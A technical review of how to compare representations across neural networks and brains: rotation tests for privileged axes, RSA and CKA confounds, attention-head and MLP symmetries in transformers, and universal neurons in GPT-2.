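If every offset is equally good, units' preferred angles will recur across training runs only by chance. One network might have a unit tuned to 10° and another a unit tuned to 37°, even though both learned the same kind of code. A unit-by-unit comparison would then suggest that the axes are arbitrary, but only the preferred angles are. In both networks, each unit responds to a limited range of angles, and a random rotation of the activation space would destroy this property.

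The same problem affects the energy account of Whittington and colleagues, in which non-negative activity and an energy penalty lead neurons to represent single factors. A point on a circle has two coordinates, but the choice of horizontal and vertical is arbitrary, so there may be no factors for the units to line up with. Less symmetrical stimuli can restore a preference for particular axes. If a network saw only the four stimuli at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, its average total activity would be cos φ + sin φ, and the L1 penalty would be lowest with one unit per stimulus. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth leave open how little symmetry is enough to remove the preference.

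A researcher could make a metric insensitive to the offset by trying every possible shift and keeping the best score. For the rotated characters, this would mean shifting the rows and columns of one network's similarity matrix together until it best matched the other's. The researcher would have to know that the images lie on a circle, and in what order, but nobody has a complete list of the symmetries in a set of ordinary photographs.

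Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth suggest that methods based on how a network stretches its inputs, such as the metric similarity analysis of Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, might help, but object that these methods require full knowledge of the stimulus distribution. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, however, estimate their measure for images without an explicit description of the set the images come from. Their measure doesn't help with a circle, though. It compares the most and least stretched directions at each point, and a circle has only one direction, so any two smooth codes that stretch it everywhere would count as identical.

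### Stimuli that make different systems look alike

The structure of the stimuli can also raise similarity scores between networks that have little in common. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* gives an example from the first layer of ResNet-18. Two networks with heavy random noise added to their weights had a CKA of 0.99, while a network trained on ImageNet (a large set of labelled photographs) and a version of it retrained on CIFAR-10 scored only 0.95. Images with similar pixels tend to produce similar responses in early layers, whatever the weights. The comparison used only 20 images, which may also have raised the 0.99, because CKA is high even for unrelated representations when there are few stimuli.

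The proposed correction treats the similarity matrix of the raw images as a confounder. It subtracts the best-fitting multiple of that matrix from each network's similarity matrix and compares what remains. This reduced the random pair's score to 0.43 and the trained pair's to 0.72, which puts them in the expected order. In the fourth of eight blocks of layers, corrected CKA distinguished all 50 pairs of trained networks from random ones, while ordinary CKA distinguished at most 28%. From the fifth block on, neither version distinguished more than a few.

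The correction doesn't remove the effect of the offset. If the raw images' similarities respect the symmetry, the best-fitting multiple is the same at every offset, so the method subtracts the same matrix each time and the differences between offsets remain.

More elaborate confounds can produce high RSA scores even when two systems rely on different features. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, trained one convnet on ordinary CIFAR-10 images and another on copies in which the position of a single altered pixel indicated the category. They placed the pixels so that the distances between them mirrored the distances between categories in the first network. The second network classified images perfectly with the pixel and almost at chance without it. On images with the pixel, its RSA score with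 the first network was nearly as high as the score between two normally trained networks. The score was much lower when the pixel positions didn't mirror the first network's geometry, or when the test images had no altered pixel.

Dujmović and colleagues found the same with recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques, an area involved in object recognition. Networks that relied entirely on a small patch matched the recordings as well as networks trained on natural images. For human brain data, the team got a match without copying the brain's geometry, by placing the pixels according to an ordinary hierarchy of categories, with faces near bodies and animate things far from inanimate ones.

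That last result makes accidental confounds more plausible, since colours, textures and shapes may follow the same hierarchy in natural images. But Dujmović and colleagues inserted all their confounds deliberately, and they acknowledge that their experiments can't show whether similar confounds explain published matches between networks and brains.

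## Tests for shared axes in convnets and brains

RSA and CKA cannot detect whether two systems with a shared geometry represent it with similar units. Li, Yosinski and colleagues compared units directly in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained several convnets from different random starting weights, then matched single units with single units, single units with small sets of units, and groups with groups. Only some features appeared reliably in several networks. Groups of units often spanned the same few dimensions in different networks, but the individual axes within those dimensions differed.

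A correlation between two paired units is hard to interpret on its own, because networks with the same geometry will have some well-correlated pairs whatever their axes. Later studies therefore rotate one system's axes, which preserves its geometry, and measure how much the correlations fall.

### Channels, positions and fair rotations

A convolutional filter applies the same weights at every position in an image. A layer with 64 filters and an 8-by-8 grid of positions outputs 4,096 numbers per image but has only 64 sets of weights. The natural axis is therefore the whole channel, not one position within it.

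The simplest way to handle positions when comparing channels is to average each channel over the grid, which gives one number per channel and image. Averaging lets researchers compare layers with different grids, but it discards where and how widely a channel responded. For example, the responses (4, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) over four positions have the same average.

Williams and colleagues kept the positions and counted each one as an extra stimulus. Researchers who do this should hold out whole images for testing, because neighbouring positions in an image tend to produce similar responses. In their brain comparisons, De Varda and colleagues similarly held out whole passages of text, because sentences from the same passage share content.

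The rotation should respect the grid as well. If x(p) is the list of channel values at position p, the next convolution computes

y(p) = Σ_δ K_δ x(p + δ),

where δ runs over the filter's small window and K_δ holds the weights for each offset. Suppose the same rotation R acts on the channels at every position. Replacing each K_δ with K_δRᵀ leaves y unchanged, so the next convolution can undo the rotation completely.

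A rotation of all 4,096 numbers would also preserve the distances between images. But it would mix values from opposite corners of the image, and a convolution with a small window cannot in general separate them again. The matching score might then fall because the rotation scrambled the layout, even if the channels' tuning didn't matter. Rotating only the channels avoids this problem and gives the same result whether it is done before or after averaging over positions.

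### The rotation test, step by step

Khosla and colleagues introduced the test for vision and hearing, and de Varda and colleagues later applied it to language models. Let X be the system whose axes the researcher will rotate and Y the target, with the same stimuli in the rows of both. The version for comparing two networks has five steps:

1. **Split the stimuli.** De Varda and colleagues used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.
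2. **Match the units.** For each unit j of Y, find the unit m(j) of X whose training responses have the highest absolute correlation with it. Several units of Y may share a partner, so the two systems can have different widths.
3. **Score the matches.** Keep these pairs fixed and average their correlations on the test stimuli. Reverse the sign of a pair's correlation if it was negative in training.
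4. **Rotate and repeat.** Replace X with XQ, where Q is a random rotation, and repeat the matching and scoring.
5. **Estimate the ceiling.** Search for the rotation of X that gives the best matches, and score it on the same test stimuli.

With s_j as the sign of the training correlation, the score in step 3 is

score = (1/d_Y) Σ_j s_j corr(X_m(j), Y_j),

where d_Y is the number of units in Y.

Step 3 requires new stimuli because step 2 picks the best of many candidates. With 100 training stimuli and 1,000 units of pure noise, the best absolute correlation with a given target would be about 0.33. On new stimuli, the expected correlation between that unit and the target is zero.

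De Varda and colleagues also applied partial rotations. Any rotation consists of separate turns in perpendicular planes, and α sets what fraction of each turn to apply. At α = 0.5, a 60-degree turn becomes a 30-degree turn. They used 11 values of α from 0 to 1 and averaged over 10 random rotations. If the native axes are special, the score should fall as α rises.

To search for the best rotation, they wrote it as Q = exp(S), where S is any matrix with Sᵀ = −S. Every such S gives a valid rotation, so gradient descent can adjust its entries freely. They started the search from the native axes and used the validation stimuli to choose which step to keep. Gradient descent can miss the best solution, so the true ceiling may be higher than the estimate.

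### How to read a drop

Suppose a layer has d uncorrelated units with equal variance, and a researcher compares it with an exact copy. With enough stimuli, the native score is 1. After a random rotation, each unit's best partner is a mixture of all the original units, and the expected score depends on d.

| Units d | Native score | Score after a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 64 | 1 | 0.33 |
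| 512 | 1 | 0.14 |

Activity in real layers usually varies much more in some directions than in others. If one strong pattern, such as the overall contrast of the image, dominates a layer's activity, most rotated axes will also follow that pattern. Both scores can then be high, which makes the drop small. The drop therefore depends on the layer's width and variance as well as on how well the axes match, so raw drops from different layers are hard to compare.

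An average also doesn't show how many units match. Suppose 10 of 100 target units score 0.9 on the native axes and 0.3 after rotation, while the other 90 stay at 0.3. The average falls from 0.36 to 0.30, just as it would if all 100 units went from 0.36 to 0.30. Only the individual units' scores can distinguish a few strong matches from a slight tendency shared by all units.

The rotation preserves every distance, so a reliable drop shows that the native axes match the target better than chance. The drop doesn't show what the units represent or whether later layers use them.

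### Agreement between brains and convnets

Khosla and colleagues applied their methods to several types of neural data and to convnets trained on natural images or sounds. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks with different designs and learning objectives, and between brains and networks trained on input from the same sense. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. De Varda and colleagues reported that the native axes in perceptual cortex and convnets came much closer to the best possible rotation than those in language models did.

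An older example comes from the primary visual cortex, where many neurons respond to a small striped patch with a particular orientation and stripe width. Yamins and Nayebi note that similar filters appear in the early layers of convnets trained only to classify photographs. But this agreement is only about the type of unit, since two networks could both have striped filters and still differ in the exact orientations, just as two codes for a circle can have different offsets.

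Khosla and colleagues found that the axes of convnets aligned with the brain's, which is evidence about where the axes come from. Parts of the human visual cortex respond selectively to faces, places or food. This selectivity could reflect how much these categories matter to people, but they don't matter to convnets.

They also report that matching the axes separated models of the brain that standard metrics barely distinguished. This is plausible because two models with similar geometries can have different units. But better separation doesn't by itself make a metric more accurate. A useful test would be whether the models with better-matched axes also predict new brain data or behaviour better.

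Khosla and colleagues claim three advantages for the privileged axes: fewer active neurons, less wiring to later areas, and better generalization under biologically realistic constraints. The earlier example of a face unit and a house unit shows how the first two could arise. On the native axes, a face activates one unit, and a later neuron needs one connection to detect it. On axes P and Q, the face activates both units, and the later neuron needs two connections, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, to recover the original face response. After a random rotation of a 100-unit layer, it would generally need 100 connections instead of 1.

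The advantage in generalization must depend on a constraint too. Ridge regression learns equally well from either set of axes, because a rotation doesn't change its penalty, but a learner that can use only a few connections does better if a few units carry the information it needs. These advantages might help explain why evolution would favour certain axes. They are a weaker explanation for convnets, because standard training doesn't penalize the number of connections.

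### Training networks towards and away from a reference

In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested another explanation, that certain axes help a network perform its task because its activation functions treat each unit separately. They trained 100 copies of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and 80 copies of MyrtleCNN, a smaller convnet, on CIFAR-10 for 20 passes through the training images.

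Each network was trained to classify images and to make one of its layers either as similar as possible to the same layer of a reference network or as different as possible from it. Similarity was measured by soft matching, which pairs units by their tuning. The statistical tests imply that each group had ten networks per layer, and therefore that the experiment covered five layers of AlexNet and four of MyrtleCNN.

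For every layer, the networks trained towards the reference classified images more accurately than those trained away from it (p < 0.0001). The gap was larger in deeper layers. Srivastava and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis that privileged axes improve performance under constraints such as nonlinear activation functions.

The experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the axes from that of the geometry, though. A network can lower its soft-matching score by rotating its units, but also by representing different information or losing information the task needs. Training towards a good network's layer might also help because it supplies useful features. A cleaner experiment would reduce the match between units while holding the Procrustes or CKA score with the reference constant. Comparing both groups with networks trained only to classify would show whether alignment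 helped, avoidance hurt, or both.

The rotation experiment by Brown and colleagues controls for geometry better, because rotating a trained layer before its nonlinearity leaves all distances there unchanged. Their result shows that a layer needs axes suited to its nonlinearity. Unlike the result of Srivastava and colleagues, it doesn't depend on a reference network, but it gives no evidence that separate networks should end up with the same axes.

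### Specialised units without an output nonlinearity

In *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, Robinson and Bonner (2025) found non-arbitrary axes in some layers whose outputs don't pass through a nonlinearity, which suggests that the nonlinearity isn't the whole explanation. They used brain scans of one person viewing photographs, along with five network designs: AlexNet, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches.

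They first used a regularised regression to predict each voxel's activity from all the units in a layer. They then ranked the units by the size of their weights across voxels, kept only a top percentage, and fitted the regression again. Repeating this for different percentages showed how few units could predict the brain activity. As a baseline, they ran the same procedure on randomly rotated axes.

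For comparison, they also rotated the layer onto its principal components, the directions that capture the most variance with the fewest axes. Their summary score is essentially

(native − random) / (principal components − random),

so 0 means no more specialisation than chance and 1 means as much as the principal components. Using a ratio makes layers with different variances easier to compare than the raw drop does.

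Some vision transformers reached the level of the principal components even though their layer outputs have no nonlinearity. The architecture alone can't explain this result. With the same transformer design, self-supervised training (on images without labels) and training to match images with text both led to more specialisation than training to classify labelled images.

Robinson and Bonner suggest that the optimizer may be a cause, because common optimizers keep separate running statistics for each weight and so treat the native axes differently from rotated ones. For at least some of these models, the explanation could be simpler, because transformers often have a few coordinates with very large activations. These could make the native axes resemble the principal components even if the other coordinates have no special tuning. The study covers only one person's brain, and it measures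 how concentrated the useful information is, not whether separate networks have the same units.

Other work treats the axes of vision transformers as arbitrary. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) cites a 2024 version of Khosla and colleagues' study for the claim that the residual stream has no privileged axes. Its own experiments match units between two families of vision transformers, DINOv2 and ViT-MAE, after averaging over patches. Allowing a rotation before matching improved the alignment.

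This improvement shows that the native axes weren't the best available, but it doesn't show that they were arbitrary, because axes can fall well short of the best rotation and still beat a random one. Testing whether they were arbitrary requires a comparison with random rotations. Robinson and Bonner's results with that baseline suggest that the answer varies between vision transformers.

### Agreement lost and regained at each layer

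Where researchers record activity also affects how similar networks appear. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani and colleagues looked for the narrowest class of functions that accurately maps one animal's responses onto another's, using separately trained networks as stand-ins for animals. When they recorded activity after a softplus nonlinearity, ridge regression between corresponding layers of two networks was only moderately accurate in the middle layers, which seemed to suggest that the networks had learned very different representations.

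However, the networks were close to linearly related before each nonlinearity. The nonlinearity disrupted that relationship, and the next layer's weighted sums largely restored it.

A nonlinearity can make one network's activations harder to predict linearly from another's. Suppose network A has two uncorrelated units with normally distributed values and equal variance, and network B has the same two values rotated by 45 degrees. Linear regression predicts A from B perfectly before a ReLU, but the pooled R² is only 0.70 after both networks apply one.

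The pattern in Thobani and colleagues' networks is therefore evidence of shared geometry with imperfectly matched axes. Networks can agree again at the next layer without matched units. The four-unit codes for a circle, at offsets of 0 and 45 degrees, also disagreed only after the ReLU and still gave identical outputs.

Yamins and Nayebi's exact theorem doesn't rule out such mismatches in trained networks, because their agreement before each nonlinearity is only approximate.

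The pattern matters for comparisons with brains because neuroscientists mostly measure activity after the nonlinearity. Thobani and colleagues liken the values before the nonlinearity to the voltage changes that incoming signals cause in a neuron, and the values after it to the neuron's average firing rate. A linear map between firing rates may understate how similar two brains are. The voltage changes are hard to measure, so they developed a class of maps that works on responses recorded after the nonlinearity.

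### Other reasons for shared axes

Networks might share axes because of their data or design, regardless of the solution they eventually find. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) examined when and where agreement arises by comparing vision networks with linear regression, Procrustes and unit matching. Procrustes aligned the networks almost as well as regression did. Unit matching gave lower scores, but they were still well above chance.

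Nearly all of the eventual agreement appeared within the first epoch of training, long before the networks reached their best accuracy. This suggests that the agreement comes more from the image statistics, the architecture or early training than from the final solution to the task. On images unlike the training data, early layers stayed closely aligned while deeper layers diverged.

That divergence fits a weakness of any matching test. If cows usually stand on grass in the test images, a unit that responds to cows will correlate with a unit that responds to grass. Holding out images from the same collection doesn't help, because the held-out cows stand on grass too. Images of cows without grass, or grass without cows, would reveal the difference. Dujmović and colleagues demonstrated this weakness for RSA, and it also affects tests that match single units.

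Labels are another source of shared axes. A classifier's last layer has one output for each category, so two networks trained on the same categories share those axes. The layers just before it might have some of the same axes as a result. Shared labels can't be the only cause of the agreement Khosla and colleagues found, because they also found it between networks with different learning objectives.

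Sparse responses can make the drop in correlation after rotation look larger. Suppose a unit is on for only 5% of the stimuli. A rotated axis mixes many units, so its values are often close to normally distributed, and a normally distributed variable can't correlate with that unit above 0.47, while another sparse unit could match it perfectly. Sparseness alone can't create a match, since two sparse units that respond to unrelated stimuli won't correlate on new ones. But a general pressure towards sparse responses could lead two networks given the same images to the same axes, even if they perform different tasks.

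Each voxel in a brain scan averages the activity of many neurons. If neurons with different tuning were mixed at random, this averaging would blur their axes much as a rotation does. Voxels that match across people therefore suggest that neurons with similar tuning lie close together. They don't show that individual neurons match across people, because a weak preference shared by many neurons could produce the same signal.

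If noise is unequal across voxels, rotating them can lower the average correlation even when the axes don't matter. Suppose two voxels have uncorrelated signals with a variance of 1, and only the second has noise, with a variance of 3. A perfect model of the signals correlates at 1 with the first voxel and 0.5 with the second, for an average of 0.75. Rotating the voxels by 45 degrees spreads the noise evenly, and both correlations become 0.63 even if the model rotates with them. De Varda and colleagues avoided this by rotating the network and leaving the voxels fixed. They also kept only the voxels with the most repeatable responses.

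Their score for each voxel depends only on its best-matching unit, so it can be high even if most of the network's units have no counterpart in the brain. Kohitij Kar, Sabine Muzellec and colleagues tested the opposite direction with recordings from primate neurons, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All*. They used 1,320 photographs and realistic synthetic images, plus 300 altered versions such as outlines and drawings.

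The vision models predicted the neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the models' internal features poorly. Neurons from one brain did not predict another brain's neurons this poorly. The model features that aligned with the brain also predicted human behaviour better than those that didn't. Convnets could therefore share many of the brain's axes and still rely on others that the brain lacks. A test that measures only how well the models predict neurons would miss those extra axes.

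## MLP units and attention heads in transformers

A transformer block has two branches. The attention branch moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) branch then processes each token separately. Each branch reads the residual stream r, usually after a normalization step, and adds its output back:

y = r + Attention(norm(r)),

r_next = y + MLP(norm(y)).

A transformer's MLP applies a nonlinearity to each hidden unit, so the units cannot be mixed without changing what the MLP computes. An attention head applies its nonlinearity only to the scores between tokens, so its internal coordinates can be mixed almost freely without changing its output, as long as the weights are adjusted to compensate.

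### Hidden units in the MLP

In its older form, the MLP is the one-hidden-layer network discussed earlier. If x is the normalized input for one token, the output is

b + Σⱼ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ).

The earlier results therefore apply: reordering the hidden units preserves the function and mixing them does not, while ReLU units also allow positive rescaling.

GPT-2 uses GELU, and rescaling a GELU unit's input can't be offset by rescaling its outgoing weights. Doubling the input from 1 to 2 multiplies the output by 2.32, but doubling it from −1 to −2 multiplies the output by 0.29, so the outgoing weights would need a different correction for each input.

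Many newer models, including the Llama family, use a gated unit called SwiGLU. Each unit has two sets of incoming weights, one for a gate g and one for a second value u, and its activation is

h = SiLU(g) × u, where SiLU(g) = g/(1 + e⁻ᵍ).

If g = 2 and u = 3, the activation is SiLU(2) × 3 ≈ 1.76 × 3 = 5.28. Doubling the weights that produce u doubles the activation, and halving the outgoing weights restores the original output. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) lists this rescaling among the symmetries of transformers. The factor can be negative, because reversing the sign of both u and the outgoing weights leaves the output unchanged. The weights that produce g cannot be rescaled this way, because SiLU is not proportional to its input.

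| Hidden unit | Rescaling that preserves the function | Reversing the activation's sign |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All incoming weights and the bias, by a positive factor | No |
| GELU | None | No |
| SwiGLU | The weights for u, by any nonzero factor | Yes |

Two SwiGLU models could therefore contain the same unit with opposite signs, so a matching score should use absolute correlations. CKA and RSA scores would also depend on each unit's arbitrary scale, as they do with ReLU units.

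Making the hidden axes arbitrary by rotating the activations would require an extra step while the model runs. The outgoing weights can undo the rotation, but the rotation has to happen after the nonlinearity. *GaugeQuant* (2026), which looks for rotations that make models easier to store at low precision, notes that the model's existing weights can't fully absorb such a rotation.

### The freedom inside an attention head

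An attention head computes three vectors for each token, called its query, key and value. It multiplies the normalized inputs X, with one row per token, by weight matrices W_Q, W_K and W_V. The score between two tokens is the inner product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by √d, where d is the number of coordinates in the head. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights that add up to 1. These weights form the attention pattern P. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O:

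P = softmax(XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ/√d),

O = P X W_V W_O.

Let R be any invertible d-by-d matrix. Replacing W_Q with W_QR and W_K with W_K(R⁻¹)ᵀ preserves every score, because

(XW_QR)(XW_K(R⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = XW_Q R R⁻¹ (XW_K)ᵀ = XW_Q(XW_K)ᵀ.

Similarly, replacing W_V with W_VS and W_O with S⁻¹W_O preserves the output for any invertible S.

In a simple example, a head has two internal coordinates and reads two input coordinates, and R has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). Matrices below are written as lists of their rows, in order.

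| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Query weights W_Q | (2, 1), (0, 1) | (2, 3), (0, 1) |
| Key weights W_K | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0), (−1, 1) |
| Product W_QW_Kᵀ | (2, 1), (0, 1) | (2, 1), (0, 1) |

A token with input (1, 0) has the query (2, 1) before the change and (2, 3) after it. A token with input (0, 1) has the key (0, 1) before and (−1, 1) after. The inner product of this query and key is 1 both before (2 × 0 + 1 × 1) and after (2 × (−1) + 3 × 1). A researcher who studied only the second query coordinate would see it triple for the first token, although the head computes exactly what it did before.

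These changes do not affect the two products. W_QW_Kᵀ determines which tokens attend to which others, and W_VW_O determines what the head adds to the residual stream when it reads a token. Whole heads can be reordered, but they cannot in general be mixed, because each has its own softmax. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* lists the same three kinds of freedom: invertible changes to queries and keys, invertible changes to values and outputs, and reordering of the heads.

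The attention pattern determines the scores only up to a constant for each query. For example, scores of 2 and 3 give the same softmax weights as scores of 7 and 8. In a head without rotary encoding, adding one fixed vector to every key has no effect on the pattern because it changes all of a query's scores by the same amount.

### Rotary encoding and shared key–value heads

Many current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which groups the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Each pair rotates at its own speed. The attention score between two tokens then depends on the distance between them as well as on their content.

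This removes most of the freedom between queries and keys, because R must now have the same effect whether it comes before or after the position-dependent rotations. The change in the 2×2 example does not meet this condition. If the distance between the tokens rotates the key by 90 degrees relative to the query, the original key (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0), and its inner product with the query (2, 1) is −2. After the change, the key (−1, 1) becomes (−1, −1), and its inner product with the query (2, 3) is −5.

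With rotary encoding, the only changes within each pair of coordinates that preserve the attention scores are a rotation shared by the query and key, and a rescaling of the query that the key reverses. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that the full symmetry of attention with rotary encoding consists of these changes, any invertible change to the values that the output projection reverses, and the reordering of heads. For a head with 128 coordinates, rotary encoding reduces the number of free parameters in the query–key symmetry from 128² = 16,384 to 128.

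Rotary encoding makes a head's query and key coordinates partly identifiable because each pair of coordinates has a fixed rotation speed. The direction within a pair is still arbitrary, but it does not affect the pair's contribution to each attention score. In principle, researchers could compare that contribution between matched heads of two models without searching for corresponding pairs.

Grouped-query attention, another common design, makes several query heads share one key head and one value head. All the query heads in a group must undo any change to their shared keys. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) counts the freedom that remains when a model uses both grouped-query attention and rotary encoding. In a layer with 32 query heads, 8 shared key–value heads and 128 coordinates per head, the freedom between queries and keys falls from 32 × 128²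 = 524,288 parameters to 8 × 128 = 1,024. The freedom between values and outputs falls only to 8 × 128² = 131,072, because rotary encoding doesn't affect it.

Both designs still allow queries to be multiplied by a constant and keys divided by it without changing the model's output. Some methods rank heads by the size of their gradients, which measure how much small weight changes affect the loss. *Same Function, Different Gradients* points out that the rescaling of queries and keys changes their gradients in opposite directions, so it can change the ranking.

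### What the weak–strong theorem covers

Yamins and Nayebi apply weak–strong equivalence to each branch. They again assume that affine maps relate networks A and B, here at the branch's input and output. The earlier proof then applies directly to an MLP branch with ReLU or softplus units, so every used hidden unit in network A has its own matching unit in network B.

For attention, they match whole heads by their attention patterns and outputs, and treat two heads as the same if they differ only by R and S. The proof needs three more assumptions:

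- **Each head is used and distinct.** Its pattern and output vary over the task, no other head in the layer behaves the same way, and the network cannot delete the head or merge it with another.
- **The inputs identify the head.** Two heads that behave identically on the task must be the same up to R and S. It is enough for the inputs to vary so much that they determine the relevant parts of both weight products, provided that the head has no unused internal coordinates.
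- **No head is split.** One head in B must reproduce all of a head's behaviour in A, rather than several heads sharing the work.

As with units, a task that requires 9 of a layer's 12 heads then guarantees partners for at least 75% of them.

Under the first assumption, a head whose attention pattern never changes doesn't count as used, even if it looks active, because its output is a linear function of its input. Two heads with the same pattern can merge into one if the sum of their value–output products has rank no greater than a single head's internal dimension.

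Yamins and Nayebi also extend zippering to transformers. They start with two networks whose representations agree at the end of a block, match the MLP units, subtract the MLP's contribution from both networks, and solve for the residual stream before the MLP. They then do the same for the attention branch. This gives matching units and heads throughout the network, but only an affine relationship between the residual streams. They argue that this explains the weak unit-level matches Kapoor and colleagues found in vision transformers, since those tests used residual coordinates.

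With LayerNorm, a common normalization step, two networks can have identical residual streams after an MLP even if no affine map relates their streams before it. Suppose the residual stream before the MLP is (t, −t) in network A and (t + g, −t + g) in network B, where g is the first coordinate of A's stream after normalization. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the coordinates, so both networks have the same normalized values. In A, one ReLU unit receives g and adds ReLU(g) to both residual coordinates. In B, the unit receives −g and adds ReLU(−g) to both. The two networks then have identical residual streams, because g + ReLU(−g) = ReLU(g). But g is a curved function of t, so no affine map relates their streams before the MLP.

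Yamins and Nayebi prove that such cancellations are exceptional if suitable networks without them exist and the architecture doesn't force them. This example also wouldn't work in Llama models, whose normalization doesn't subtract the mean.

A larger limitation is that the transformer theorems assume exact agreement and cover only ReLU and softplus MLPs. GPT-2 uses GELU, and a SwiGLU unit multiplies functions of two different inputs, so it lacks the form the proof requires. For most current language models, the theorems can guide a search for matches but don't guarantee that any exist.

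### Matching the parts of two models

These symmetries suggest the following procedure for comparing two transformers:

1. Run both models on the same text, divided into the same tokens. Record each MLP unit's activation after the nonlinearity and before the outgoing weights, and record each head's attention pattern.
2. For each MLP unit in one model, find the unit in any layer of the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly. Use absolute correlations for SwiGLU.
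3. Repeat the search after randomly rotating the hidden activations in each layer of the second model, and compare the two scores.
4. For each head, find the head in any layer of the other model with the most similar attention pattern.
5. Check whether the matched heads also have similar outputs or weight products.

Step 4 can overstate how similar two heads are, because many heads put most of their attention on the first token when their function doesn't apply to the input. Two heads that each put 0.9 of their attention on the first token, and the remaining 0.1 on different tokens, have patterns with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Leaving out the first token and rescaling the rest would reduce the similarity to 0. The rotation baseline doesn't apply to heads, since an attention pattern has no arbitrary axes. The best matches in an untrained model of the same design could serve as a baseline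 instead.

Step 5 matters because two heads can read the same tokens and copy different information from them. The weight products make this visible, but they are written in residual coordinates, which may differ between the models. A researcher must first fit a linear map between the residual streams. If T maps A's normalized inputs to B's, and U maps A's branch outputs to B's, matched heads should satisfy

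(W_QW_Kᵀ)_A = T (W_QW_Kᵀ)_B Tᵀ and (W_VW_O)_A U = T (W_VW_O)_B,

apart from differences that the softmax or the inputs don't reveal. Attention patterns need no such map, which makes them easier to compare first.

### Neurons that recur across training runs

The best-known search for recurring MLP units used five GPT-2 models trained from different random initializations. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) recorded every neuron's activations on 100 million tokens and found the neuron most correlated with it in each of the other four models. As a baseline, they measured the neuron's best correlation with a randomly rotated version of each other model's layers. They called a neuron universal if its best correlation exceeded this baseline by more than 0.5, averaged over the four models.

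In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was similar in Pythia-160M (1.26%) but higher in GPT-2 small (4.16%). A neuron with a good match in one comparison model usually had good matches in all four. Among universal neurons, the strongest and weakest matches differed by only 0.105 on average.

Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as expected of neurons that detect specific features. The other neurons' inputs were typically close to normally distributed. Gurnee and colleagues could interpret most of the universal neurons and sorted them into a few families. Some responded to a particular letter, some to a comma in the previous token, and some to medical text. One made the model less likely to predict numbers between 1700 and 2050, which are usually years.

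The percentage depends heavily on the threshold, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose it. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (Nandan, Chou and colleagues, 2025) repeated the analysis at three points in the training of five GPT-2 small models, using 5 million tokens.

| Training steps | Universal at a threshold of 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58% | 4.74% | 2.00% |
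| 200,000 | 10.99% | 5.56% | 2.35% |
| 300,000 | 11.33% | 5.71% | 2.41% |

Most universal neurons had therefore appeared by the first checkpoint, a quarter of the way through training. At the next checkpoint, over 80% of them were still universal, and in the last two of the 12 layers over 90% were.

Nandan and colleagues also tested neurons' importance by setting their outputs to zero. Removing the universal neurons changed the models' predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while removing all the others reportedly changed little. Taken literally, the second result would mean that about 94% of MLP neurons contribute almost nothing. That would be surprising enough to need replication, ideally with a comparison that removes random groups of other neurons matched to the universal ones in number and activity.

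### Heads that recur

Similar attention heads can form in different layers in different training runs. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracked heads that mainly attend to the previous token in the Pythia models. Across models, these heads tended to emerge after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, but the layers in which they formed varied considerably between random seeds and more between models. Matching heads across models by layer and head number would therefore miss many real matches.

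Some heads are also more reproducible than others. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) used 100 prompts to compare heads across repeated training runs of the same architectures. In a model with eight layers of eight heads, the middle layers were clearly less stable than the early and late ones. Some layers were uniformly stable or unstable, while others had a mix of stable and unstable heads.

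The lower scores could mean that the middle layers compute different things in different runs. They could also mean that the runs divide the same computation differently among heads, which the no-splitting assumption of Yamins and Nayebi excludes. Comparing the combined output of a layer's heads, as well as the individual heads, would help separate these explanations. If the combined outputs agree up to a linear map but individual heads have no match in other runs, splitting or redundancy is the more likely cause.

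### Several features in one unit

Most MLP neurons fail the test for universality, but they aren't necessarily arbitrary, and the models may still have learned the same features. One reason neurons can fail even then is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units by giving the features overlapping patterns of activity. This works well if only a few features are present at a time.

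For example, suppose each feature activates a different pair of units. Four units have six possible pairs, so they can represent six features, and each unit responds to three of them. If only units 1 and 2 are active, the feature must be the one assigned to that pair, but knowing only that unit 1 is active leaves three possibilities. When several features occur together, even the activity of all four units can be ambiguous. If all four are active, the features present could be those for pairs 1–2 and 3–4, or those for pairs 1–3 and 2–4.

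Units that each respond to several features can still be privileged. Suppose 100 units represent 200 independent features of equal variance. Each feature activates two units, so each unit responds to four features if they are spread evenly. A unit's correlation with each of its four features is 0.5. After a random rotation, the best of the 100 axes would have a correlation of only about 0.2 with a given feature. De Varda and colleagues draw this distinction between responding to several things and being no better than a random mixture.

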